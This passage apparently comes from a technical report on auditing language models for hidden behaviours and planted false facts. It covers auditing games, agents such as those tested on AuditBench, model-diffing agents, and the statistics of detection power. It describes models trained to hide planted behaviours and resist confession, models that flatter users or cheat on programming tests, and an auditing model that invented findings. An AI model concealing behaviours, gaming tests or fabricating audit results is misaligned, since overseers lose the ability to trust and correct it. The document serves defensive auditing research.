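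Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's answers and let it continue, a technique called prefilling. One opening was a tag for a hidden scratchpad followed by "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention". In hundreds of continuations, the team noticed repeated references to reward models and to an Oxford study. They planned to search the training data for those words, but a search for a recurring fictional name turned up a document first. The name was an unintended byproduct of the model that wrote the documents, like the Dr. Elena Rodriguez who appeared throughout the CDD output.

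Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the planted behaviours and never found their cause. One direct question about the Oxford study on reward model biases would have been enough, because the model describes the study when asked and can list all 52 biases. But the team had no reason to ask about an Oxford study, just as an auditor with no leads has no reason to ask about cakes.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of access, because the teams differed in size and experience, and team 4 came from outside Anthropic. But it shows that good auditors can spend 70 hours talking to a model without reaching a subject that the model would discuss freely. They can also misread a clue. The model kept adding atomic numbers and national populations in brackets, which was one of the planted preferences, and some teams searched those figures for coded messages.

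### Agents that play the same game

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but an agent can start fresh any number of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three agents that do different parts of an audit.

The investigator agent played Marks and colleagues' auditing game using chat, searches of the training data and tools for reading the model's internal states. A single run won 13% of the time. Its main weakness was settling on an early hypothesis and continuing to gather evidence about it. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the win rate rose to 42%.

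That improvement is smaller than it may look. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would give a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴). Anthropic ran many more, so either the runs tended to fail together or the combining agent often overlooked a correct finding among wrong ones. The 13% may also overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic developed and tested it on the same game.

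Of the other two agents, one writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test separated models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent holds hundreds of short conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but produced many transcripts for a person to read.

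Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released later in 2025, also tests for a wide range of behaviour. It expands each seed, a short written instruction, into a conversation of several turns with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcripts on qualities such as how concerning or bizarre the behaviour was. A recipe with the wrong oven temperature would probably score low on both, so an auditor looking for a planted falsehood would have to change the judge's instructions as well as the seeds.

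### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of auditing agents so far. It introduces 56 test models built from Llama 3.3 70B, the collection on which other researchers tested SVD rank truncation. Each model plays an invented assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

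Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. One was SDF on 40,000 documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and the other was training on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to confess, using two methods. The weaker method used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models. Before the training against confession, SDF models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%. After the stronger method, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

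The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, keeps a research log and a running list of candidate behaviours. In every tool setting, it can chat with the audited model and give it system prompts. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. A run succeeds if a grading model decides that any guess describes the planted behaviour. The researchers tried 13 tool settings and ran the agent 16 times on every model in each, for a total of 896 runs per setting. The table gives the overall success rates they report for individual settings.

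| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent removes the chat template and lets the model continue raw text, much like the near-empty openings in CDD. In user sampling, the model writes the user's side of the conversation. In the versions with generated prompts, a second model writes 20 or 100 different prompts from a short hint, and the agent receives all the results together. The remaining settings give the agent sparse autoencoder features, another kind of steering, the logit lens, or activation oracles (models trained to describe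 another model's activations in words).

Most of the gain came from the SDF models. With generated text-completion prompts, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs against SDF models with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% against those with the stronger training. There were as many conversation-trained models as SDF models, so the overall success rate of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than plain chat.

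Tools for reading internal states followed the same pattern. On SDF models with the weaker training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four points.

As with SVD rank truncation, the good results on SDF models are encouraging only if the attacker planted the falsehood with documents. A knowledge edit doesn't train the model on documents that it could later reproduce. AuditBench has no edited models. Its conversation-trained models are only a loose substitute, but the agent's poor results on them suggest that text completion would help little in finding a falsehood planted by an edit.

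### Why good tools did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by giving the tool's output directly to a grader. Some tools that produced clear evidence in these tests did not improve the agent's results.

The agent often didn't use the tools it was given, and it never tried single-prompt text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had to write its own prompts, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the SDF behaviours that generated prompts reliably revealed. When it could prefill the model's answers, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. Much of the benefit of the generated prompts therefore came from asking many varied questions without relying on the agent to think of them.

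Other tools distracted the agent from questions that would have worked. For each model, the researchers ran Petri three times on each of its 106 standard seeds and gave the agent summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre transcripts. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised. Agents with the summaries succeeded more often on models that defer to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone) but less often on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare (37, compared with 60). Steering models towards honesty was more harmful because it made them admit to faults they didn't have.

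Agents also drew wrong conclusions from good evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic throughout each conversation. This was explicit in the Petri summaries, but agents reported it as flattery. For a model that cheats on programming problems, sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code.

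These failures would matter even more when auditing for a planted falsehood. An agent that reads "Frozen" and "Precision" in a Diff Mining list has to think of baking, then ask about oven temperatures rather than butter. A program could do part of this work by generating 100 factual questions for every suspicious word and leaving the agent to read the answers.

In a few cases, the agent's success depended almost entirely on a tool. The model that favours Anthropic researchers behaves normally with everyone else, so plain chat rarely revealed the favouritism. One tool made the model write users' messages, and the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as an Anthropic researcher and as someone from another company, asking the same questions in each role. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the SDF model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained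 model, both with the weaker training against confession. An auditor could likewise have a suspect model write several hundred users' questions and see which subjects come up too often.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so 35.5% should not be taken as the limit for today's agents. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools and agents to narrow as agents improve. That prediction is hard to check because later work on AuditBench has tended to change the tools and keep the same agent. *Introspection Adapters*, for example, reports the best results on AuditBench, using the collection's standard agent. Those results show that training a model to describe itself is a useful tool, but they don't show how much a stronger agent would achieve with chat alone.

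Another new tool lets the agent test a hypothesis even when it can't find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but let only a small fraction of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context learns it more easily. They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, the model reached 64% of the score it reached with all of them free. For two behaviours it wasn't known to have, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, it reached 0%.

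They haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. To write the examples for a planted falsehood, the auditor would also need to know the false claim already, and then it is usually easier just to ask the model about it. The method might still be useful if the attacker had hidden the falsehood behind a secret trigger.

### Agents that question two models at once

An agent with a reference model can put every question to both the audited model and the reference, then look for differences. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a simple version. The agent has at most ten turns, and in each it can send a set of prompts to both models and get up to five answers per prompt. It has to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. The researchers ran it from 50 different starting prompts (seeds). The agent's later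 questions depend on what it has already seen, unlike the fixed set of 1,000 prompts that Kempf and colleagues used.

To test the agent, the researchers gave one of two otherwise identical models a secret instruction that applied only when a prompt met some condition. For example, the model might reply in French to prompts under 30 words, or avoid the letter "e" when a prompt contained quotation marks. They scored each finding from 0 to 1, with half the credit for the behaviour and half for the condition, and gave partial credit for versions that were too narrow.

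They also counted how many of the 50 starting prompts met each condition. All 50 were in English, 22 contained a number, 6 had words in quotation marks, 4 mentioned an animal and none had spelling errors. The agent has to reach the rarer conditions by exploring on its own. It solved many of these problems fully or partly, including one where the condition was words in quotation marks, and it was generally better at finding what had changed than when the change appeared. In one run, the model switched to British spelling if a prompt contained spelling errors, but the agent missed this and reported a difference in whether the models called themselves Gemini.

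Having two models helped most with subtle changes. The researchers tried making answers about 10% longer, reversing the usual indentation of Python code, and reversing the usual way of formatting mathematics. The two-model agent almost always scored higher than a nearly identical agent that saw only one model. In one example, the indentation changed only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The two-model agent noticed that one model indented by two spaces and the other by four, though it missed the connection with animals. The single-model agent reported that the model named nearly all its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby, which may well have been true but had nothing to do with the planted change. A wrong fact is also easier to notice when a second model gives the right one.

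The agent failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user is a woman, which Kempf and colleagues also tested. It reported that the trained model gave shorter answers, used less formatting and mentioned being an AI less often. Spot checks suggested that these differences were real, and Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model's many side effects. But an auditor can't choose to audit only models without side effects. Finetuning that plants a falsehood may also change the model's style, and a style difference appears in every answer. A careful knowledge edit should cause fewer side effects, so this kind of agent may be better suited to auditing edited models than models trained with SDF.

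The agent's instructions are a more serious problem for finding a planted falsehood. Under them, the agent must look for systematic, general differences and avoid any that are "too narrow", meaning they apply to only a few prompts. A single false fact affects only a few prompts, so the agent could see 350°F from one model and 450°F from the other and still leave the difference out of its report.

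Suppose each of the 50 runs asks 100 different questions and the hit rate is 1 in 1,000. The falsehood would appear in about 10% of runs, or roughly five of the 50, usually as one odd answer. Following up every factual disagreement would give the agent about five chances to find it, but under the original instructions the agent might discard all five. The auditor can fix this by asking the agent to report any factual disagreement that persists when it repeats and rewords the question, however few prompts are affected, though this will also produce more reports of ordinary mistakes to check.

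### Narrow flaws in clinical models

None of these tests involved a flaw as narrow as one false fact. Two studies from November 2026 come closer, although the audited models make clinical decisions from a short list of numbers and are not language models.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, using 25 facts about each patient. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. In some copies, the model underestimated the risk for a particular group. In others, it reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and had access only to their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three failures were on the model with the smallest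 reversed effect.

That is an impressive result, but these flaws were easier to find than a planted falsehood in several ways:

- The affected groups contained between 6% and 13% of patients, and the jumps changed the predictions for at least a fifth of them. At a hit rate of 6%, an auditor choosing patients at random needs only 49 questions for 95% confidence.
- The agent wrote code that could test a whole array of invented patients in one call. A typical run made 12 calls, but it could examine far more than 12 patients.
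- The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for.
- All the questions varied the same 25 inputs, so the agent could change one at a time and watch the prediction move. Facts about cakes and insulin don't lie along a common scale.

A script written for these three kinds of flaw found all 24, so an agent isn't always necessary once the auditor knows what to look for. The agent also reported many other problems, but 60% of the reports that a program could check failed.

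In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) included a much narrower flaw. Their small networks decide whether a request for radiotherapy planning can go to an automatic system or needs a physicist. A request that names a missing body structure should always go to a physicist. In three networks, they planted an exception for requests with a target volume between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

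Claude Opus 5.5 could send each network up to three sets of 50 requests. It found all five broader flaws it had the chance to test this way, such as a rule the network ignored, but found the narrow exception in only one of three networks. The range it reported there was 4.5 times too wide and passed the researchers' test only because they had sampled the true range heavily. When the same model read the networks' weights instead, it also found the exception in one of three networks, but a different one.

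The agent's 150 requests were enough to find the exception only if it suspected the right conditions. Volumes ranged from 80 to 400 cubic centimetres, and the exception covered 4/320, or 1.25%, of that range. In the researchers' general test set, only a fifth of requests had a missing structure, so a random request would hit the exception at most 0.25% of the time. With 150 random requests, the chance of at least one hit is no more than about 31%. If the agent had put a missing structure in every request and kept everything else acceptable, that chance would have been about 85%. If it had also suspected the volume, about 80 requests spaced 4 cubic centimetres apart would have been certain to include a hit.

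The most reliable method did not use an agent. The protocol was simple enough to write as code, so the researchers compared each network's decisions with the correct ones on about 400,000 requests. This separated every flawed network from every healthy one, and checking all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to check it automatically against a large reference work, which takes far more computing time and covers only the facts in that work.

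### From broad behaviours to one false fact

An agent's success at finding broad behaviours is a poor guide to whether it will find a single false fact, mainly because far fewer questions reveal the fact. If a model flatters the user in half its answers, an agent has a 99.9% chance of seeing it within ten questions. If only 1 in 1,000 questions reveals a falsehood, an agent will usually miss it even after asking 100. A stronger agent will notice more in the answers, but that doesn't help if none of them contains the falsehood.

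The agent also has to recognise the falsehood. It can see that a model has started flattering people without any outside information, but it can spot a wrong oven temperature only if it knows the right one. Current models know enough to catch the cake claim, but they would have more trouble with obscure facts, or with events after their knowledge cutoff unless they can search the web.

The most direct evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where chat-only agents described the change in detail for only 1% of models, even with 50 questions and an earlier version to compare. Slocum and colleagues had more success with four-turn conversations, but these relied on SDF making the planted subject prominent. Training choices that make the subject less prominent would probably weaken text completion too.

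An agent is therefore more useful for following up a lead than for finding the first one. If model diffing suggests that the falsehood is about baking, a few dozen questions may be enough to find the false claim, and the agent can then find out what else it affects. Without a lead, the auditor should use the agent mainly to ask many varied questions and read the answers.

What the agent finds can depend on how the auditor briefs it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) makes this point about behaviours such as flattery. For a planted falsehood, the auditor should tell the agent that the target may be one wrong fact and that a single odd answer is worth pursuing. The agent should also record every fact it tests, so that the auditor can see what it left out.

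The auditor should also decide which facts each run starts with. Suppose the falsehood concerns one of 10,000 candidate facts, a question about that fact always reveals it, and 50 runs ask 100 questions each. If every run gets its own 200 facts, the runs cover 5,000 different facts and have a 50% chance of success. If they choose facts at random, some will overlap, and the chance falls to 39%. If they all keep returning to the same 500 suspicious-looking facts, they cover only 5% of the list. Copies of one model are likely to pick the same facts, so running more of them adds little unless the auditor assigns them different ones.

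## Telling a planted falsehood from an ordinary mistake

Most wrong answers that an audit finds are ordinary mistakes. Suppose an auditor asks a model 100,000 factual questions and checks the answers against a reference work. The model gets 10,000 wrong through ordinary mistakes and one more wrong because of a planted falsehood. A wrong answer picked at random then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the planted one.

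The auditor can shorten the list by putting every entry through further checks. A check helps if planted falsehoods pass it more often than ordinary mistakes do:

new odds = old odds × (share of planted falsehoods that pass) / (share of ordinary mistakes that pass)

The shares in this table are made up, to show how the count falls.

| Check, and what keeps an entry on the list | Ordinary mistakes that pass | Ordinary mistakes left | Chance that the planted falsehood is still listed |
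|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10,000 | 100% |
| Repeat the question: same wrong answer every time | 60% | 6,000 | 95% |
| Reword it: same wrong answer in most wordings | 50% | 3,000 | 86% |
| Ask the reference model: different answer | 5% | 150 | 85% |
| Ask unrelated models: none makes the same mistake | 67% | 100 | 83% |
| Search for sources: none gives the wrong answer | 50% | 50 | 79% |

After all five checks, an entry still has only about a 1 in 64 chance of being the planted falsehood, but the list has shrunk from 10,000 entries to 50, few enough for a person to investigate. Comparison with the reference model shortens the list the most, because that model learned from the same text as the suspect and so makes most of the same mistakes. Without it, 1,000 entries would remain.

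The order of the checks doesn't affect the final count, so the auditor should leave the slowest, usually the search for sources, until last. The table treats the checks as independent, but a mistake that survives repetition is more likely than average to survive rewording too, so the real list would probably be longer.

### Measured error rates

An ordinary error rate of 10% is realistic for hard questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark covering fields such as law, health and business. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 24% wrong on an earlier edition, *AA-Omniscience*, and GPT-5.5 got about 37% wrong in still earlier figures from Artificial Analysis. The benchmark has since dropped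 some easy questions, so these figures aren't strictly comparable.

Benchmark writers choose difficult questions, so a model should do better on everyday facts like oven temperatures than on benchmarks, though it may do worse on obscure facts. Hu and colleagues hand-checked 100 statements from their crawl of GPT-4.1's knowledge and found 14% false, a somewhat lower rate than in their automated check.

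The error rate also depends on whether the model may decline to answer. When Gemini 4 Argon doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise declines. If it got 60% of the questions right, it would get 1.6% wrong (0.04 × 0.4), and the list would start at 1,600 entries. Pressing a model to guess raises the error rate. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* added an instruction saying that a guess is more useful than "I don't know", and the share of questions that models declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Auditors should therefore let the model decline, since a model that firmly holds a planted belief will usually answer anyway.

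### How much the checks remove

Repeating a question filters out only some ordinary mistakes, because a model can give the same wrong answer consistently. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that students had collected by asking models each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to graduate-level science questions at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those stable answers were wrong. Together with its overall accuracy, these figures imply that about 71% of its wrong answers were this stable, compared with 83% of its right ones. Just under half of the wrong answers from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini were this stable. Some of the stability came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options, so an auditor who uses multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options.

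This check may work less well on better models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen and Llama models of different sizes each question 15 times. As the models grew, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer, but errors that were identical every time stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

Rewording the question rules out more ordinary mistakes, because ordinary knowledge is sensitive to wording. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that many answers that were right at first became wrong for at least one of several paraphrases of the question, so an answer that switches between true and false is not a sign of tampering. However, the auditor should not require the same wrong answer in every wording, because that could exclude a weakly planted falsehood.

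The value of asking unrelated models depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In tests of one kind of truth probe on 15 models, ρ averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both accept 4.2% if they are from the same family and 3.3% if they are not. A second model from another family would then share about a third of the suspect's mistakes, which gives the 67% in the table. One from the same family would share 42%, so changing family helps only a little.

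Other measurements of how often models share errors vary widely. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5 14B repeated every time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The 87% figure excludes models that answered correctly, and multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models are especially likely to agree when both are wrong, so asking the best available models may remove more ordinary mistakes from the list than asking weak ones.

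### Signs of planting and their innocent causes

An entry that remains after the checks may show further signs of planting, but a bad source in the training data can produce all of them. Suppose a company trains its model on a scanned cookbook in which the scanning software misread every 350 as 450. The model may now believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F, even though nobody planted that claim.

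Slocum and colleagues' SDF models stuck to their planted claims when questions were reworded or their answers were challenged, so a firm wrong answer is stronger evidence of planting than a hesitant one. But a model repeats popular misconceptions just as firmly, because it has read them many times. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training text as one possible cause of the repeated errors they observed, though they haven't tested this.

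**Agreement among related answers.** If a model says 450°F, writes it into recipes and warns against a mould that is safe only to 425°F, the belief is more than a slip. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, measure this kind of agreement for true facts by multiplying how often the model gets the main question right by the geometric mean of how often it gets related questions right. An auditor could adapt the score by counting answers that fit the suspicious claim instead of correct ones. If the model always says 450°F, and its answers to three related questions fit that figure 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, the score is

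1 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6)^(1/3) = 0.76

The agreement score provides information that repeating a question does not. Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In a test with misleading answers from other models, accuracy fell by 17.6% on the facts with the highest agreement scores and by 28.8% on those with the lowest.

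However, a high score doesn't show whether a falsehood was planted or learned from a bad source. A model that learned from an old textbook that Pluto is a planet will also give nine as the number of planets. A low score doesn't rule out planting either, because knowledge edits often leave related answers unchanged.

When a model supports a suspicious claim with an expert or study that appears in no known source, the evidence of planting is stronger if the same detail comes up in separate conversations, because details that a model makes up on the spot tend to vary. But models also reuse some of their inventions. Google DeepMind's diffing agent found that Gemini 3 Flash kept reusing the name "Elias Thorne" in short stories. The auditor should therefore check whether a name appears only with the suspicious claim, and whether other models produce it too. Failing to find a source is weak evidence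 that the detail was invented, since it may come from an out-of-print book. Finding a source doesn't rule out planting either, because an attacker who poisons training data may have put the claim on web pages.

**A sharp change from the reference model** is the most useful of the four signs, especially if answers about nearby facts have barely changed. An honest update can also cause such a change. In the cookbook case, the reference model would give 350°F and the updated model 450°F, while answers about bread might stay the same.

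### Patterns that appear by chance

An auditor who looks at enough answers will find a suspicious pattern even in a clean model. Google DeepMind's diffing agent has instructions to test for differences at the 5% significance level. At that level, a test for a difference that doesn't exist comes out positive one time in 20. If each of 50 runs made one test on identical models, they would report 2.5 false findings on average. If each run tested ten separate patterns, about 20 of the 50 would report at least one false finding (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%).

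The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if there is no real difference) with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Ding used Holm's method to check twelve correlations between how stable a model's answers were and whether they were right, and all twelve passed.

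Both corrections require the auditor to know how many tests there were. The auditor often can't know this, because a person or an agent reading transcripts considers and drops many patterns without counting them. It is safer to write down the hypothesis, including the wrong answer it predicts, and then test it on questions that were not used in the search.

Suppose each of the 10,000 ordinary mistakes has a 50% chance of recurring each time the question is reworded. The auditor tries three new wordings and keeps the entries that are wrong in all three. About 1,250 ordinary mistakes will pass by luck. Because the auditor used these three results to select the entries, they can't also count as evidence that an entry was planted. The auditor therefore asks 20 fresh questions about each remaining entry and requires the predicted answer at least 17 times. About two of the 1,250 ordinary mistakes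 should pass, while a planted falsehood with a sensitivity of 0.9 would pass 87% of the time.

Liu and Yang show that a test on new data can rule out most of the relationships an auditor reports. Besides looking for flaws, their auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean stroke models, such as two symptoms that together raise the risk more than expected. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs. Even among the 103 relationships that first passed a check on the original training data, only 33% held in the later patients.

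Fresh questions protect against luck but not against misconceptions. The cookbook model would pass the 20-question test easily.

### False alarms from automated auditors

Auditing agents add false alarms, because an agent told to find something may invent it. In September 2026, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted typos, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 3 of 6 planted errors when given one paper at a time and 18 of 30 in small batches, but only 4 of 144 when given 48 papers in six batches of eight.

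In the large test, the model output invented phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and reasons, instead of reporting that it had failed. The planted phrases, such as "dolphin choir", were similarly absurd, so the model had apparently inferred what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

The cause isn't clear, because the model had to fetch the papers from web addresses and may have failed to open them. The study also tested only one model, with one run of each kind. But its remedy takes little effort and applies to any audit. A program should check that every quotation in the agent's report appears in the transcript. This will catch an agent that reports an answer the suspect never gave, though it can't show whether a quoted answer is false.

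Even a genuine quotation may not point to a planted falsehood. For one paper, the model reported six errors that nobody had planted, and Parekh and colleagues didn't determine whether they were real mistakes in the paper. An auditor looking for a planted falsehood will have many findings like these.

A long list of problems doesn't suggest that a model is flawed. Liu and Yang's auditor listed an average of 17.3 problems for clean models and 10.0 for flawed ones. Most of the reports that failed the researchers' check described something real but too small to pass. Of all the checkable reports, 15% described something the researchers couldn't find in the model.

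The order of the list was more informative. In 68 of the 69 runs that found the planted flaw, the agent put it first. But lists for clean models also have a top item, and in 11 of 24 runs on those models it was a problem the researchers couldn't find. It makes sense to investigate the top item first without assuming it was planted.

An auditor can measure an agent's false alarm rate by running it on two copies of the same model, where any difference it reports must be false. Google DeepMind did this and found a low rate. Its researchers expect the rate to fall substantially if one agent run proposes a difference and a separate run tests it. If 50 runs on identical copies produce three findings and 50 runs on the suspect model and its reference model produce five, the extra two could easily be due to chance.

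This control doesn't account for real differences with innocent causes, such as the shorter answers of the model trained to assume that its user is a woman. To account for those, the auditor needs a copy of the reference model with similar but harmless finetuning. If the agent reports as many factual changes in that copy as in the suspect model, the changes in the suspect model are weak evidence of a planted falsehood.

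### False, changed, or changed on purpose

To conclude that an answer is false, the auditor needs good sources, such as a drug's official label for a dose or several independent cookbooks for an oven temperature. Other models are a poor substitute. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions about Colombian law correctly, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them. The best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

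To conclude that a belief was changed, the auditor has to compare the suspect model with an earlier version, the reference model. The auditor should ask both models the same questions several times, with the same system prompt and settings and with web search off, because a difference in any of these could change the answers. If no earlier version exists, an edit-detection classifier may offer some evidence of a change, but a false answer alone offers none. If the pretraining data was poisoned, the model may never have held the true belief, so the auditor would have to look for the false claim in the training text instead.

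The model's answers can't settle whether someone changed the belief on purpose. For that, the auditor needs the training documents, records of who added them and when, and an explanation of where they came from. A single misread cookbook suggests an accident, but thousands of generated articles, reports and textbook pages that all support 450°F and quote the same fictional baker are very hard to explain as one. Even then, the purpose may be harmless, because researchers plant falsehoods to build test models, and someone could release one of those models by mistake.

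## What an audit that finds nothing shows

An audit that finds nothing makes a planted falsehood less likely, but how much less depends on how likely the audit was to detect one and how likely the falsehood was to begin with. Suppose the model had a 10% chance of containing a planted falsehood, and the audit had an 80% chance of finding it if it was there. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 contain a planted falsehood, and the audit misses 20 of them. The other 900 are clean, so 920 models pass, and 20 of those, or about 2.2%, contain a planted falsehood.

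In general, if π is the prior probability, D is the detection power and f is the share of clean models in which the audit wrongly reports a planted falsehood, the chance that remains after a clean result is

π(1 − D) / (π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

The example takes f to be zero. If f were 10%, the answer would rise only to 2.4%. With f at zero, the formula gives these results:

| Prior chance | After an audit with 10% power | 50% power | 80% power | 95% power |
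|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 17% | 4.8% |

Readers will disagree about the prior, so an auditor should always report the detection power and let them do the update themselves.

Whether 2.2% is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a rule. If releasing a bad model does L times as much harm as delaying a good one, and the prior odds that the model is bad are O, the audit has to multiply those odds by 1/(L × O) or less. With L = 100 and a 10% prior (odds of 1 to 9), the limit is 0.09, so the audit needs a detection power of at least 91%. If its power is 80%, the model should not be released yet.

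### Measuring detection power with known plants

An auditor can measure detection power with an auditing game, in which a separate team plants falsehoods in copies of the model. The auditor can't calculate it from the hit rate, because nobody knows the hit rate of a falsehood that may not exist. Kaur calls the altered copies positive controls, and notes that AI companies routinely build them but almost never report how often their tests find the planted falsehoods.

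Suppose the auditors find 20 planted falsehoods out of 20. Detection power could still be below 100%, since a slightly weaker audit might have been lucky. The lower bound is the value of D at which 20 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

D²⁰ = 0.05, so D = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861

If auditors find 20 out of 20 test falsehoods, they can state with 95% confidence that their detection power is at least 86%. At 86% power, an audit that finds nothing would lower a 10% prior probability that the model contains a planted falsehood to about 1.5%. Finding 18 out of 20 gives a lower bound of only 72%, and a lower bound of 95% requires finding 59 out of 59.

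The bound applies only to falsehoods like the ones the team planted. Testing with twenty egregious claims planted with SDF shows very little about how well the audit would find a single AlphaEdit edit, or a plausible claim dated after the knowledge cutoff. The team should draw its facts at random from the list the audit is meant to cover, use every planting method the auditors worry about, and report the results for each method separately. Finding all ten falsehoods planted by one method gives a lower bound of 74%. Even then, a falsehood added to a finished model is probably easier to find by model diffing than one spread through a long training run.

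Auditors can also overcount their trials. If the team plants five falsehoods in each of four copies, results within a copy will tend to be similar, for example because one lucky clue leads to several falsehoods. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of falsehoods per copy and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, 20 falsehoods count as only about nine independent ones. Similarly, an agent that asks 1,000 questions, each based on the last answer, has completed only one trial. Kaur thinks the most likely way for an evaluator to exaggerate a clean result is to count each of those questions as a trial.

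The auditors also need to examine copies without a planted falsehood, because an audit that flags every model is useless for telling which ones contain a falsehood, even though it never misses one that does. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a clean result divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. If the test flags 85% of safe models, a clean result divides those odds by only 1.5.

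### When two methods miss the same falsehoods

Suppose one method has 60% detection power and another has 50%. If their misses are independent, both miss a planted falsehood in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of cases. If the first method catches everything the second does, both miss in 40% of cases, and the second adds nothing. With a 10% prior probability that the model has a planted falsehood, a clean result from both methods lowers that probability to 2.2% in the independent case and 4.3% in the other.

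The worse figure is often closer to the truth, because some falsehoods are harder to find than others by almost any method. Imagine that half of all planted falsehoods come from SDF and half from knowledge edits:

| Method | Finds SDF falsehoods | Finds edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| A and B together | 100% | 28% | 64% |

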